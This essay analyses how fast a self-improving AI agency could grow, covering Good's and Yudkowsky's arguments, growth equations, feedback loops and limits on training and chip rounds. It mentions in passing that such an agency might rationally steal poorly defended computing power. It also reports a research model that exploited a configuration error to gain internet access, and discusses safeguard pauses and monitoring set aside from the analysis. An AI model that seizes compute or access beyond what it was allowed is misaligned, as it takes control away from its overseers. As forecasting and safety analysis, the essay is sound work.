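# How fast a rational agency could improve itself by reinvesting its intelligence

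## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until their abilities far exceed any human's. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since disputed whether it could happen and, if so, how fast. The speed matters because governments and engineers would have time to watch and respond if the process took decades, but almost none if it took weeks.

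### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, in which a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Recent writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and some use the term even when people still do nearly all the work.

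Even if every machine can design a better one, intelligence may not grow without limit. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine then improves on the last, but none reaches 120. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the additional premise needed for sustained growth. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. This premise does not specify how long each step takes, so ten equal steps might take ten weeks or ten centuries.

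### Yudkowsky's formulation

Yudkowsky proposed that research begin with an idealised case, in which a rational agency is trying to improve itself as fast as possible and faces no obstacles beyond those already in today's world. The question is what rate of return on cognitive reinvestment this agency could achieve.

Cognitive reinvestment means using a system's thinking to obtain more or better thinking, through more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. An AI system reinvests when it rewrites its own code, writes a successor, designs a better chip factory, or earns money to rent more server time. Yudkowsky deliberately defined the term loosely, because a narrow definition can determine the answer in advance. For example, one could define self-improvement as an increase in an isolated system's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that reproduces it) and then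 prove that this complexity grows only logarithmically with time. The proof would be valid but irrelevant to whether a machine that fails to improve itself in this sense can still invent powerful technology.

Yudkowsky writes "agency" where others write "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. A single AI system counts, as does a firm, or ten thousand copies of one system working to a common plan. The world economy does not count, since its members compete and repeat one another's work. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wrote that if machines communicate tightly enough, whether there is one machine or several becomes a matter of definition. He thought such machines would have an advantage over human committees, whose members must communicate by speech.

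"Rational" is meant in the economic sense. The agency compares its ways of improving, buys resources where they are cheapest, invests where it expects the highest return and tries to get around obstacles. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a nuclear pile, whose uranium bricks do not push out a neutron-absorbing rod when an engineer inserts one. An estimate that assumes the agency uses only one method, such as buying chips at the going price, will therefore tend to be too low, because the agency would change methods once that one became expensive. Depending on the AI's preferences and the society around it, a rational agency might gain from breaking the law, for example by stealing poorly defended computing power. Being rational does not make the agency omniscient, so it still has to find out which ideas work.

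Finally, "achievable" means that the answer is the highest rate such an agency could reach under any plan. Real developers may fall well short of it through error, caution or rivalry, so it is an upper limit on forecasts rather than a forecast itself. If even the best plan gives slow growth, no change in anyone's incentives will produce a fast explosion.

### What stays in and what comes out

Yudkowsky sets aside monitoring regimes that might prevent an explosion, the possibility that the world economy collapses first (his example is global warming), and agents that would rather improve slowly. Like earlier writers, he holds that most goals give an agent a reason to become more capable, since capability helps with nearly anything. There could be exceptions, such as the selfish machine Good had already imagined, which did not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. Good suggested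 letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In the idealised case, the agency wants to improve as fast as it can.

Yudkowsky set these things aside because a measure to slow self-improvement is worth building only if the unslowed rate would be fast. His example is an AI designed to prefer not to improve faster than its programmers can verify, which would be difficult to build and of little use if the maximum rate were already slow. He also wanted to stop a circular dispute in which one party dismisses the explosion because monitoring would prevent it, another dismisses failures of monitoring because an explosion is impossible, and nobody fully examines either claim.

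The question still includes obstacles that exist for reasons other than slowing AI, such as the limited supply of chips, the time it takes to build factories and run experiments, and ordinary computer security. Yudkowsky assumes that people go on using firewalls, "for whatever that is worth", but excludes a global organisation that hunts for signs of self-improvement.

When he wrote, he had to take his example of such an organisation from a science-fiction novel, but by 2026 AI companies were slowing themselves. On 30 November of that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on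 AI improving*, no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Read literally in late 2026, "obstacles already present in today's world" would include these measures, which would defeat the purpose of the phrase. A 14-day wait would lengthen a round by at most 8 per cent if a new model needs six months to produce its successor, but could double it if the model needs two weeks. These are upper limits, since older models can go on working during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude models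 would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Whether 84 days is a small addition or most of the total time depends on the unslowed rate, which is what the question asks for.

The sensible baseline therefore keeps the physical and economic obstacles of 2026 and leaves out deliberate slowing. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after fixing weaknesses and tightening network restrictions, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The baseline includes the restrictions, which are ordinary computer security, but not the 11-day pause. It also includes tests that show whether a new system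 works, because an agency in a hurry would run them too.

### Three stances

Yudkowsky lays out the possible answers using the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, which is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He does not intend this as an argument by analogy, and he describes his three stances as points on a spectrum that combines several independent dimensions into one.

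In the "intelligence fizzle", where k is below 1, most tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so reinvested thinking yields only logarithmic returns. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If it adds that to its effort, the return rises to 6.915, and the next round raises it by less than 0.00001. Machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might be possible but not worth the cost of building them.

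The "intelligence combustion" scenario, with k slightly above 1, is modeled on the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. On this view, replacing brains with computers changes nothing essential, and any single AI is small beside an economy of billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it.

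Yudkowsky himself defends the "intelligence explosion" stance. Human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce substantial gains in thinking, and people have gained everything they have from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both. It could start by rewriting its software or acquiring existing hardware, which takes little time because neither requires building a new chip factory.

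### Measuring the return

The rate of return is the proportional growth in capability that reinvestment yields per unit of time. If an agency raises some measure of its capability from 100 to 110 in a year, its rate of return is 10 per cent a year. Doubling time expresses the same rate as a duration. With compounding, capability doubles in about 7.3 years at 10 per cent a year, and in about 7.3 months at 10 per cent a month.

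The elasticity of a single link in the process is the percentage change in its output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 as researchers are added, doubling their number raises progress by about 41 per cent.

All of these figures depend on what is measured. Yudkowsky points out that giving an unchanged chess program exponentially more computing power increases its search depth only linearly. If computing power doubles every year, search depth grows by a fixed amount each year, so the same machine could illustrate steady compounding or something closer to a fizzle. A doubling time therefore means little unless its author says what doubles. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so Yudkowsky prefers to reason about forms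 of growth that relate more directly to observable quantities.

### Fast, and faster and faster

The word "explosion" covers two questions that writers often merge. The first is whether reinvesting intelligence improves the agency quickly on a human timescale. The second is whether the return on that reinvestment rises as the agency becomes more capable, so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last.

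Growth can be fast without accelerating in this sense. The first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, doubled its neutron output every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before the physicists shut it down. Its k was only 1.0006, and it exceeded 1 only because of the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that output would have doubled every tenth of a second if the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k. Both cases are exponential growth at a constant rate, though their speeds differ enormously.

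Growth can also be slow for a long time while it accelerates. If capability takes 20 years to double and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, capability rises only eightfold in the first 35 years. An observer in year 20 who extrapolated from the first doubling would expect the second in year 40, but it would arrive in year 30. Under this formula, capability would grow without limit as year 40 approached, so something the formula leaves out must intervene by then.

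The three stances do not separate these questions. Yudkowsky places Hanson's forecast under steady combustion, but it has the world economy doubling in between a month and a year, which would be extraordinarily fast even if the rate then held constant. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, and growth at a constant rate could meet that definition.

The second question adds the condition that the return should rise by itself. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate rises as capability rises while outside inputs stay flat. A company's progress may instead speed up each year because it spends more each year on chips and staff, and that acceleration ends when the spending levels off. To detect self-sustaining acceleration in a real laboratory, an investigator first has to subtract what the growing budget contributed.

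## From returns to a growth curve

The returns on research determine a growth curve once a rule links the level of capability to how fast it rises. Most recent models of self-improvement use a rule that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. In his equation, progress depends on how many researchers are working and how much they have already discovered.

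In the AI version, the discoveries add up to algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches the same level with half the computing power, A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700.

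### Jones's equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ measures parallel returns, the elasticity of research progress to the number of researchers working at the same time. It is at most 1 because these researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures rising difficulty, or how much harder each improvement in A makes it to find the next proportional improvement. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

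A fixed staff therefore slows down. If its first doubling took a month and β is 0.5, ten doublings would take about 75 months. Jones attributed steady technological growth to a growing population. For A to grow at a constant rate, the extra researchers have to offset the extra difficulty exactly, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is called the returns ratio, r. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, so a staff that grows by 10 per cent a year supports growth in A of about 12 per cent a year.

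### When AI does the research

Once AI systems do all the research, L is no longer an outside input. The number of AI researchers depends on the computing power available to run them, C, and on how efficiently they use it, so in suitable units L = C · A. Economists call this product effective compute. Chips that could run 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 after A doubles, without any new hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop in words: better AI expands the research workforce, which then produces still better AI. Substituting C · A for L gives:

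dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β) = k · A^p

The growth exponent p equals 1 + λ − β, and k = δ · C^λ, which stays constant as long as computing power does. Toby Ord of Oxford University derives this form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the exponent r, though other writers use r for the ratio λ/β. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (in 1985) and Hans Moravec (in 1999) had earlier made the same substitution for AI that speeds up progress in hardware.

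The substitution assumes that people contribute nothing and that any gain in efficiency lets the same computing power run more AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power used to run finished models, whereas most estimates of efficiency concern training. A discovery that reduced the computing power needed to train models but not to run them would raise A as usually measured without adding any AI researchers.

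Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(p−1), and the value of p then determines the shape of the curve:

- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still increases without limit, but more slowly than an exponential. At p = 0 it follows a straight line, and at p = ½ it eventually grows with the square of time.
- If p equals 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
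- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. The curve is a hyperbola, which passes every finite level before a finite date. Growth that does this is called singular.

Since p − 1 equals λ − β, p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is when r is above 1. The reason is that the AI workforce grows as fast as A, so if A rises by 10 per cent, the workforce does too. A workforce growing at that rate can support 12 per cent growth in A if r is 1.2, so growth speeds up, but only 8 per cent if r is 0.8, so growth slows down.

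Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would become infinite on a particular date. A hyperbola could still describe most of A's growth, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. The hyperbola might fit only a short period but cover a very large range of capability.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of A takes one month, whether λ is 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4, and β is 0.5 in each case. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

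| λ | r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Forty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.933 | 7.5 months | 11.2 months | 14.0 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.072 | 13.9 months | 41.8 months | 17.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024, somewhat more than the 700-fold gain since 2019. The agency completes them in 14 months even in the case where growth slows down. In the accelerating case it needs a little over half that time, and the tenth doubling takes about 16 days. Only the accelerating case is singular, because its doubling times never add up to more than 14.9 months, however many doublings are included.

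Over ten doublings, the agency's starting speed matters more than which side of the threshold it is on. If r is 1.2 but the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take 14.9 months, a month longer than if r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes one month. The two agencies reach the eleventh doubling at the same time, and the one with r at 1.2 is ahead from then on. If its first doubling took a year, it would need seven and a half years for its thousandfold gain.

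The regime makes a large difference if software can improve much further. Forty doublings, a trillionfold gain, would take 14 months in the faster regime and 17 years in the slower one. The gap also widens sooner when r is further from 1.

How quickly the doublings shorten depends on β as well as r. Tadepalli shows that a one per cent rise in A changes the growth rate by β(r − 1) per cent, or p − 1 per cent in the simple model. With an r of 1.2, ten doublings take 8.6 months if λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, but 6.5 months if λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75.

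### Fast progress without amplification

The constant k sets the speed of the whole curve but has no effect on its shape. With λ at 0.6, twice the computing power shortens every doubling time by about a third and leaves p unchanged. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same separation between speed and shape in a more general model of the whole system of AI models, people and laboratories that produces the next generation of AI.

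Burtsev defines a "recursive reproduction number" as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The strength of the feedback is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, counting only the part of that gain that survives testing and makes it into a successor. Above a threshold of 1, as with the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles. When capability is the logarithm of A and the elasticities are constant, the number is λ/β, or r. Higher baseline productivity scales up both the feedback and the growing difficulty, so it speeds up progress without moving the number across 1. More computing power could still raise the number indirectly, for instance by letting a laboratory test and adopt a larger share of the improvements its AI systems propose.

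The speed of progress alone therefore cannot show whether improvement amplifies itself. Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which progress becomes harder near the limit of a research paradigm. Without feedback, research takes 96 years to cover 80 per cent of the distance to that limit. Feedback too weak ever to lift the reproduction number above 1 still cuts this to 74 years. With feedback six times stronger, the reproduction number peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again before the halfway point, yet research covers the same distance in only 25 years. These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different regimes and nobody has yet measured them precisely. They do show that a short, mild period of amplification can have a lasting effect. In this model amplification must end as research approaches the limit, though a new architecture or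 training method could move the limit further away and start another period of amplification.

### Adding up the loops

Better algorithms can speed up the search for further algorithms by several routes. Cunningham and colleagues draw each route as a loop of arrows and label every arrow with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add up the products. If the total is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining.

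The growth exponent p is the simplest application of this rule. One loop runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, with an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.5 in the example. The other runs from algorithms to AI capability and back to algorithms. If one per cent more efficiency supplies one per cent more AI labour, and that labour produces 0.6 per cent more progress, the elasticities around this loop multiply to 0.6. Adding the two loops gives p = 1.1, although each is below 1 on its own.

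Because the links in each loop are multiplied together, one weak link lowers the product for the whole loop. If one per cent more efficiency supplied only 0.8 per cent more useful labour, the second product would fall to 0.48 and the total to 0.98, so growth would no longer accelerate.

Elasticities can also change as A rises, so acceleration may be only temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They consider a system whose computing cost is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process costs 50 units at first, a tenfold improvement in that one reduces the total from 100 to 55. Even an infinite improvement would reduce it only to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improving process starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 after the tenfold gain. The spurt stalls unless AI also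 starts to improve the other process.

Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can amplify improvements collectively even when none of them does so alone. If each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 units of further improvement at home and 0.6 at the other, each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.6 by itself, but the pair has one of 1.2. A well-coordinated agency would share every useful discovery among its parts, so the combined number applies to it. Estimates based on one company in today's divided industry could miss the feedback that passes through other companies.

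Some loops pass through money, since more capable AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Several stocks then accumulate at once and feed one another, so the simple sum is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with the dominant eigenvalue of a table of elasticities, a number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback. The threshold is still 1. Their tentative calibration of the loops that run only through research puts today's AI industry below it.

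### Faster than any exponential, but not singular

Every version of the equation with p above 1 is singular, which suggests that growth faster than an exponential always leads to a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord shows that this is a by-product of using a power of A. He replaces k · A^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the total needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

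t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive as A rises. Ord calls the first condition the blow-up condition. When p is 1.1, as in the worked example, the doubling times 1, 0.933, 0.871 and so on have a finite sum. Doubling times that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum if they shrink too slowly, as the terms of the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … do.

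Ord's example is f(A) = A · log A. The proportional growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite on every date, because the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and these times add up to infinity. Each squaring of A takes the same amount of time. If A goes from 10 to 100 in one interval, it reaches 10,000 after the next and 100 million after the one after that.

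Such a law could arise if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003, partly because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that in continuous models this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions, since a little duplication or rising difficulty would end it. The range is much wider when improvement comes in separate rounds that each take time.

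### What a local measurement can settle

Suppose investigators measure the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A in a real laboratory and get 1.1. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.1, the elasticity is 1.1 at every level and A reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt is proportional to A · log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is also 1.1 when the natural logarithm of A is 10. Ten doublings later, the elasticity under the second law is about 1.06. To tell the two laws apart, the investigators would have to distinguish 1.06 from 1.10 after a thousandfold gain, and the available measurements of AI progress are far too noisy for that.

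Better instruments would not entirely solve the problem, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Any finite stretch of the climb takes a finite time, whatever the elasticity there, so measuring one cannot show whether the total time is finite. An elasticity that is above or below 1 today may not stay there. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, though an economist using the power law might mistake it for a hyperbola. Ord accepts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the rounds of improvement can shorten.

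Tadepalli's definitions distinguish local acceleration from a software intelligence explosion. Acceleration is local if the growth rate rises with A at A's current level. It counts as a software intelligence explosion only if the elasticity of the growth rate stays above some positive number as A increases without limit. This definition is clear, but nobody can verify from current data that it is met.

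How fast an agency could improve depends much less on the limit. If both laws start at the level where each has an elasticity of 1.1, and the first doubling takes one month under each, ten doublings take 7.5 months under A^1.1 and 7.9 months under A · log A. Only the first law is singular, but over this thousandfold gain the two differ by about 12 days.

### What A should measure

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale of its vertical axis. A chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Writers sometimes cite the roughly linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings as evidence of slow progress, but a linear rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A program that gains 100 points a year increases those odds by about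 78 per cent a year. Ord argues that the same ambiguity affects general measures of AI. Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they might not agree on how much more intelligent it was.

Whether growth accelerates can therefore depend on the measure. If A grows at the rate A · log A, then log A grows exponentially and log(log A) grows linearly. Whether growth is singular depends less on the measure, because when a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. The total in the loop rule is also unaffected by the scale chosen for intermediate steps. If researchers replaced their measure of AI capability with its square, the elasticity of the arrow into capability would double and that of the arrow out would halve, leaving the product unchanged. The choice of scale does matter for the quantity whose acceleration is in question.

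Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this trouble because computing power, unlike intelligence, has a natural unit, but the model then no longer describes intelligence. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, in which the number of equally able researchers keeps growing. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also use its research to become more intelligent and would presumably do so where that was more productive.

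The lower bound holds only if the AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli objects that in Jones's equation, enough researchers of low ability can replace any researcher of high ability. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own model separates efficiency, the output from each unit of computing power on tasks that AI can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

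Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities did not, for example if a shortage of data held back AI's performance outside software. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of system excel at tasks that lack a clear procedure for rating answers.

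Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers rate a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures. As the machine's success rate approaches 100 per cent, the mean time grows without limit, and a machine that never fails has an infinite score. Ord compares this with the mathematical singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to result from their choice of coordinates.

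Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind tested at any length, with perfect reliability. But it might still learn more slowly than a person from the same number of examples, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. He also doubts that growth in such a measure would shorten the rounds of improvement much, since it concerns how long a system can work without failing rather than how fast it works.

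## How long each round of improvement takes

At a k of 1.0006, neutron output in the Chicago pile doubled every two minutes. With immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The difference came from delayed neutrons, which according to Yudkowsky were only 0.6 per cent of the total and emerged when the fragments of split atoms broke down further. At a gain of 0.06 per cent per round, a doubling takes about 1,156 rounds in either case, so the average round in the real pile lasted about a tenth of a second. Immediate neutrons alone would have shortened it by a factor of 1,200, to less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

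Ord calls the time per round the generation time, by analogy with the average age of parents when their children are born. For an AI system, it runs from the start of work on an improvement until the improved system is doing the next round. Doubling time combines the generation time with the size of the gain:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(factor by which capability grows per round)

An agency that doubles its capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but its generation time is half as long.

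The pile's growth depended on both a fast loop and a slow one. For the immediate neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the chain reaction would have died out without the late neutrons, and their delay slowed its growth. Yudkowsky borrows the engineers' term "prompt critical" for an AI that can sustain its growth through quick reinvestment alone, such as rewriting its software. An AI that fell just short of this could still grow, but only at the pace of its slower loops.

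### Rounds that keep getting shorter

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described a simple model in which the generation time shrinks toward zero. Chip speed had been doubling at regular intervals, and he supposed that AI researchers running on those chips took over the work of improving them. Each doubling of chip speed would then double the researchers' speed and halve the time they need for the next doubling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a version of the model in which the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point chip speed would become infinite.

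The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, whereas real chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how far he could weaken such assumptions before growth no longer reached infinity in a finite time. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, then judged this "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that growth is exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but still reaches infinity in a finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge.

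Suppose computers add one unit of knowledge per round and the first round takes a year. If the computers in round n are n times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and so on of a year. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years, ten thousand take 9.8, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the computers are instead n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on of a year, and infinitely many rounds would take a total of about 1.64 years.

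A singularity can also be very far off. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the continuous growth equation for exponents just above 1. A quantity that starts out growing at 100 per cent a year becomes infinite after one year if the exponent is 2, but after 100 years if it is 1.01.

Suppose that no round can take less than a month. Solomonoff's first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in all. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. Chip speed then grows exponentially, 4,096-fold a year. At month 48, when chip speed becomes infinite in the original model, it has risen only 64-fold from its starting level. A year later it has risen 262,144-fold from that level.

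The floor, the shortest time a doubling can take, determines how fast the rest of the run goes. Twenty doublings, about a millionfold gain, take 48.3 months with a floor of one day, 61.5 months with a floor of one month, and 21 years with a floor of one year.

### What singular growth requires

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that when capability rises in separate rounds, growth is singular, meaning capability passes every finite level before some fixed date, exactly when the rounds' durations have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so passing every finite level takes infinitely many rounds, which fit before a fixed date only if their durations have a finite sum. If the gains did not add up without limit, capability would stay below some ceiling, however short the rounds were.

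The paper gives one example of growth that is not singular and one of growth that is, here with months as the unit. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a month and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, in just over two months. This growth is not singular because 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on has no finite sum. In the second example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a month and adds only 1/n to A, which rises from 1 to about 3 in two months. This growth is singular because all the rounds together take about 100.6 months, while the gains add up without limit. For more than eight years, though, A stays far below its value in the first example.

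Continuous equations leave out how long each round of improvement takes, because in them each gain feeds back at once. If dA/dt equals A², A becomes infinite in a finite time. If A instead rises by A² in each round of fixed length, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is faster than any exponential, but it remains finite on every date.

Because a laboratory's projects can overlap rather than proceed in separate rounds, the paper also uses a continuous equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level A had reached a fixed time earlier. Growth can again outrun every exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time. The result therefore requires only that the delay cannot shrink to zero, which is hard to doubt for any physical process.

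A short enough delay may make no practical difference. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second. Ord notes that such steps are often too brief to hear, so a continuous model works well enough. For AI, whether the delay matters depends on how long the actual loops take.

### The loops and their floors

Ord's rough durations run from seconds for improving a scaffold, through months for pretraining, to decades for a new method of making chips.

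**Scaffolds.** A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. An AI can rewrite it and restart almost at once. Serial computation limits how short a round can be, because a language model produces text piece by piece and a new scaffold has to run on some task to show whether it helps. If the goal is better performance on hour-long tasks, a full test takes about an hour. An agency could speed up the search by trying thousands of versions in parallel, using faster chips, and testing on short tasks that predict results on long ones. But the gains would probably run out soon. Ord thinks it very unlikely that a fixed model could improve without limit by redesigning its own scaffold, so this loop has short rounds but fails the theorem's other condition.

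**Fine-tuning** continues the training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples or tasks, and a small run can finish within hours. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, can take much longer, because the model has to finish a task before the training program can score the result, and the next attempts should come from the updated model. A hundred successive updates on day-long tasks would take a hundred days, however many copies worked in parallel. An agency could shorten this by scoring parts of a task separately, or by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, though these would come from a slightly outdated model.

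**Pretraining.** Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, estimated that as of March 2025 a leading model took about three months to train and frontier releases came one to two years apart. A round of improvement could be shorter than the gap between releases, since an agency could use a new model for research before selling it. Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

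More chips shorten a training run only up to a point. Training updates the model many times in sequence, with each update starting from the result of the last, and the chips must exchange results along the way. A run of a million updates, for example, takes 81 days at seven seconds each. Extra chips that cut each update to one second would shorten the run to 12 days, but adding even more would not help if the chips then spent their time waiting for one another. An agency could reduce the number of updates by putting more examples into each one, but beyond some number the extra examples add little.

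The time signals take to travel sets a much lower minimum for the length of a training run. A signal in optical fibre takes about a hundredth of a second to make the round trip between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Waiting for one round trip at each of the million updates would add less than three hours to the run. Real training involves many exchanges and large volumes of data, so the practical delay is longer. Even so, a run takes three months because of how much computation the laboratory chose to do with the chips it had, and a shorter run is physically possible.

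**Chip design.** A better chip design for existing factories doesn't speed anything up until the chips are made. Faster AI could shorten the design work and much of the checking, which engineers do in simulation. It could shorten manufacturing less, because factories have to build each chip one layer at a time. In the meantime, an agency could get some of the same benefit by rewriting the software that runs on the chips it already has.

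The most advanced chip factories print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography, and Ord estimates that designing a successor will take decades. Engineers have to build light sources, optics and materials, find out how they fail and build them again. An agency could simulate more and build many prototypes at once, but each set would still take time to build and test.

The agency might also avoid the chip industry altogether. Yudkowsky sketches an AI that designs proteins, orders them from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular factories that make faster processors. Some laboratories advertise a 72-hour turnaround, but that covers only one order, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how many orders and failed attempts the whole project would need.

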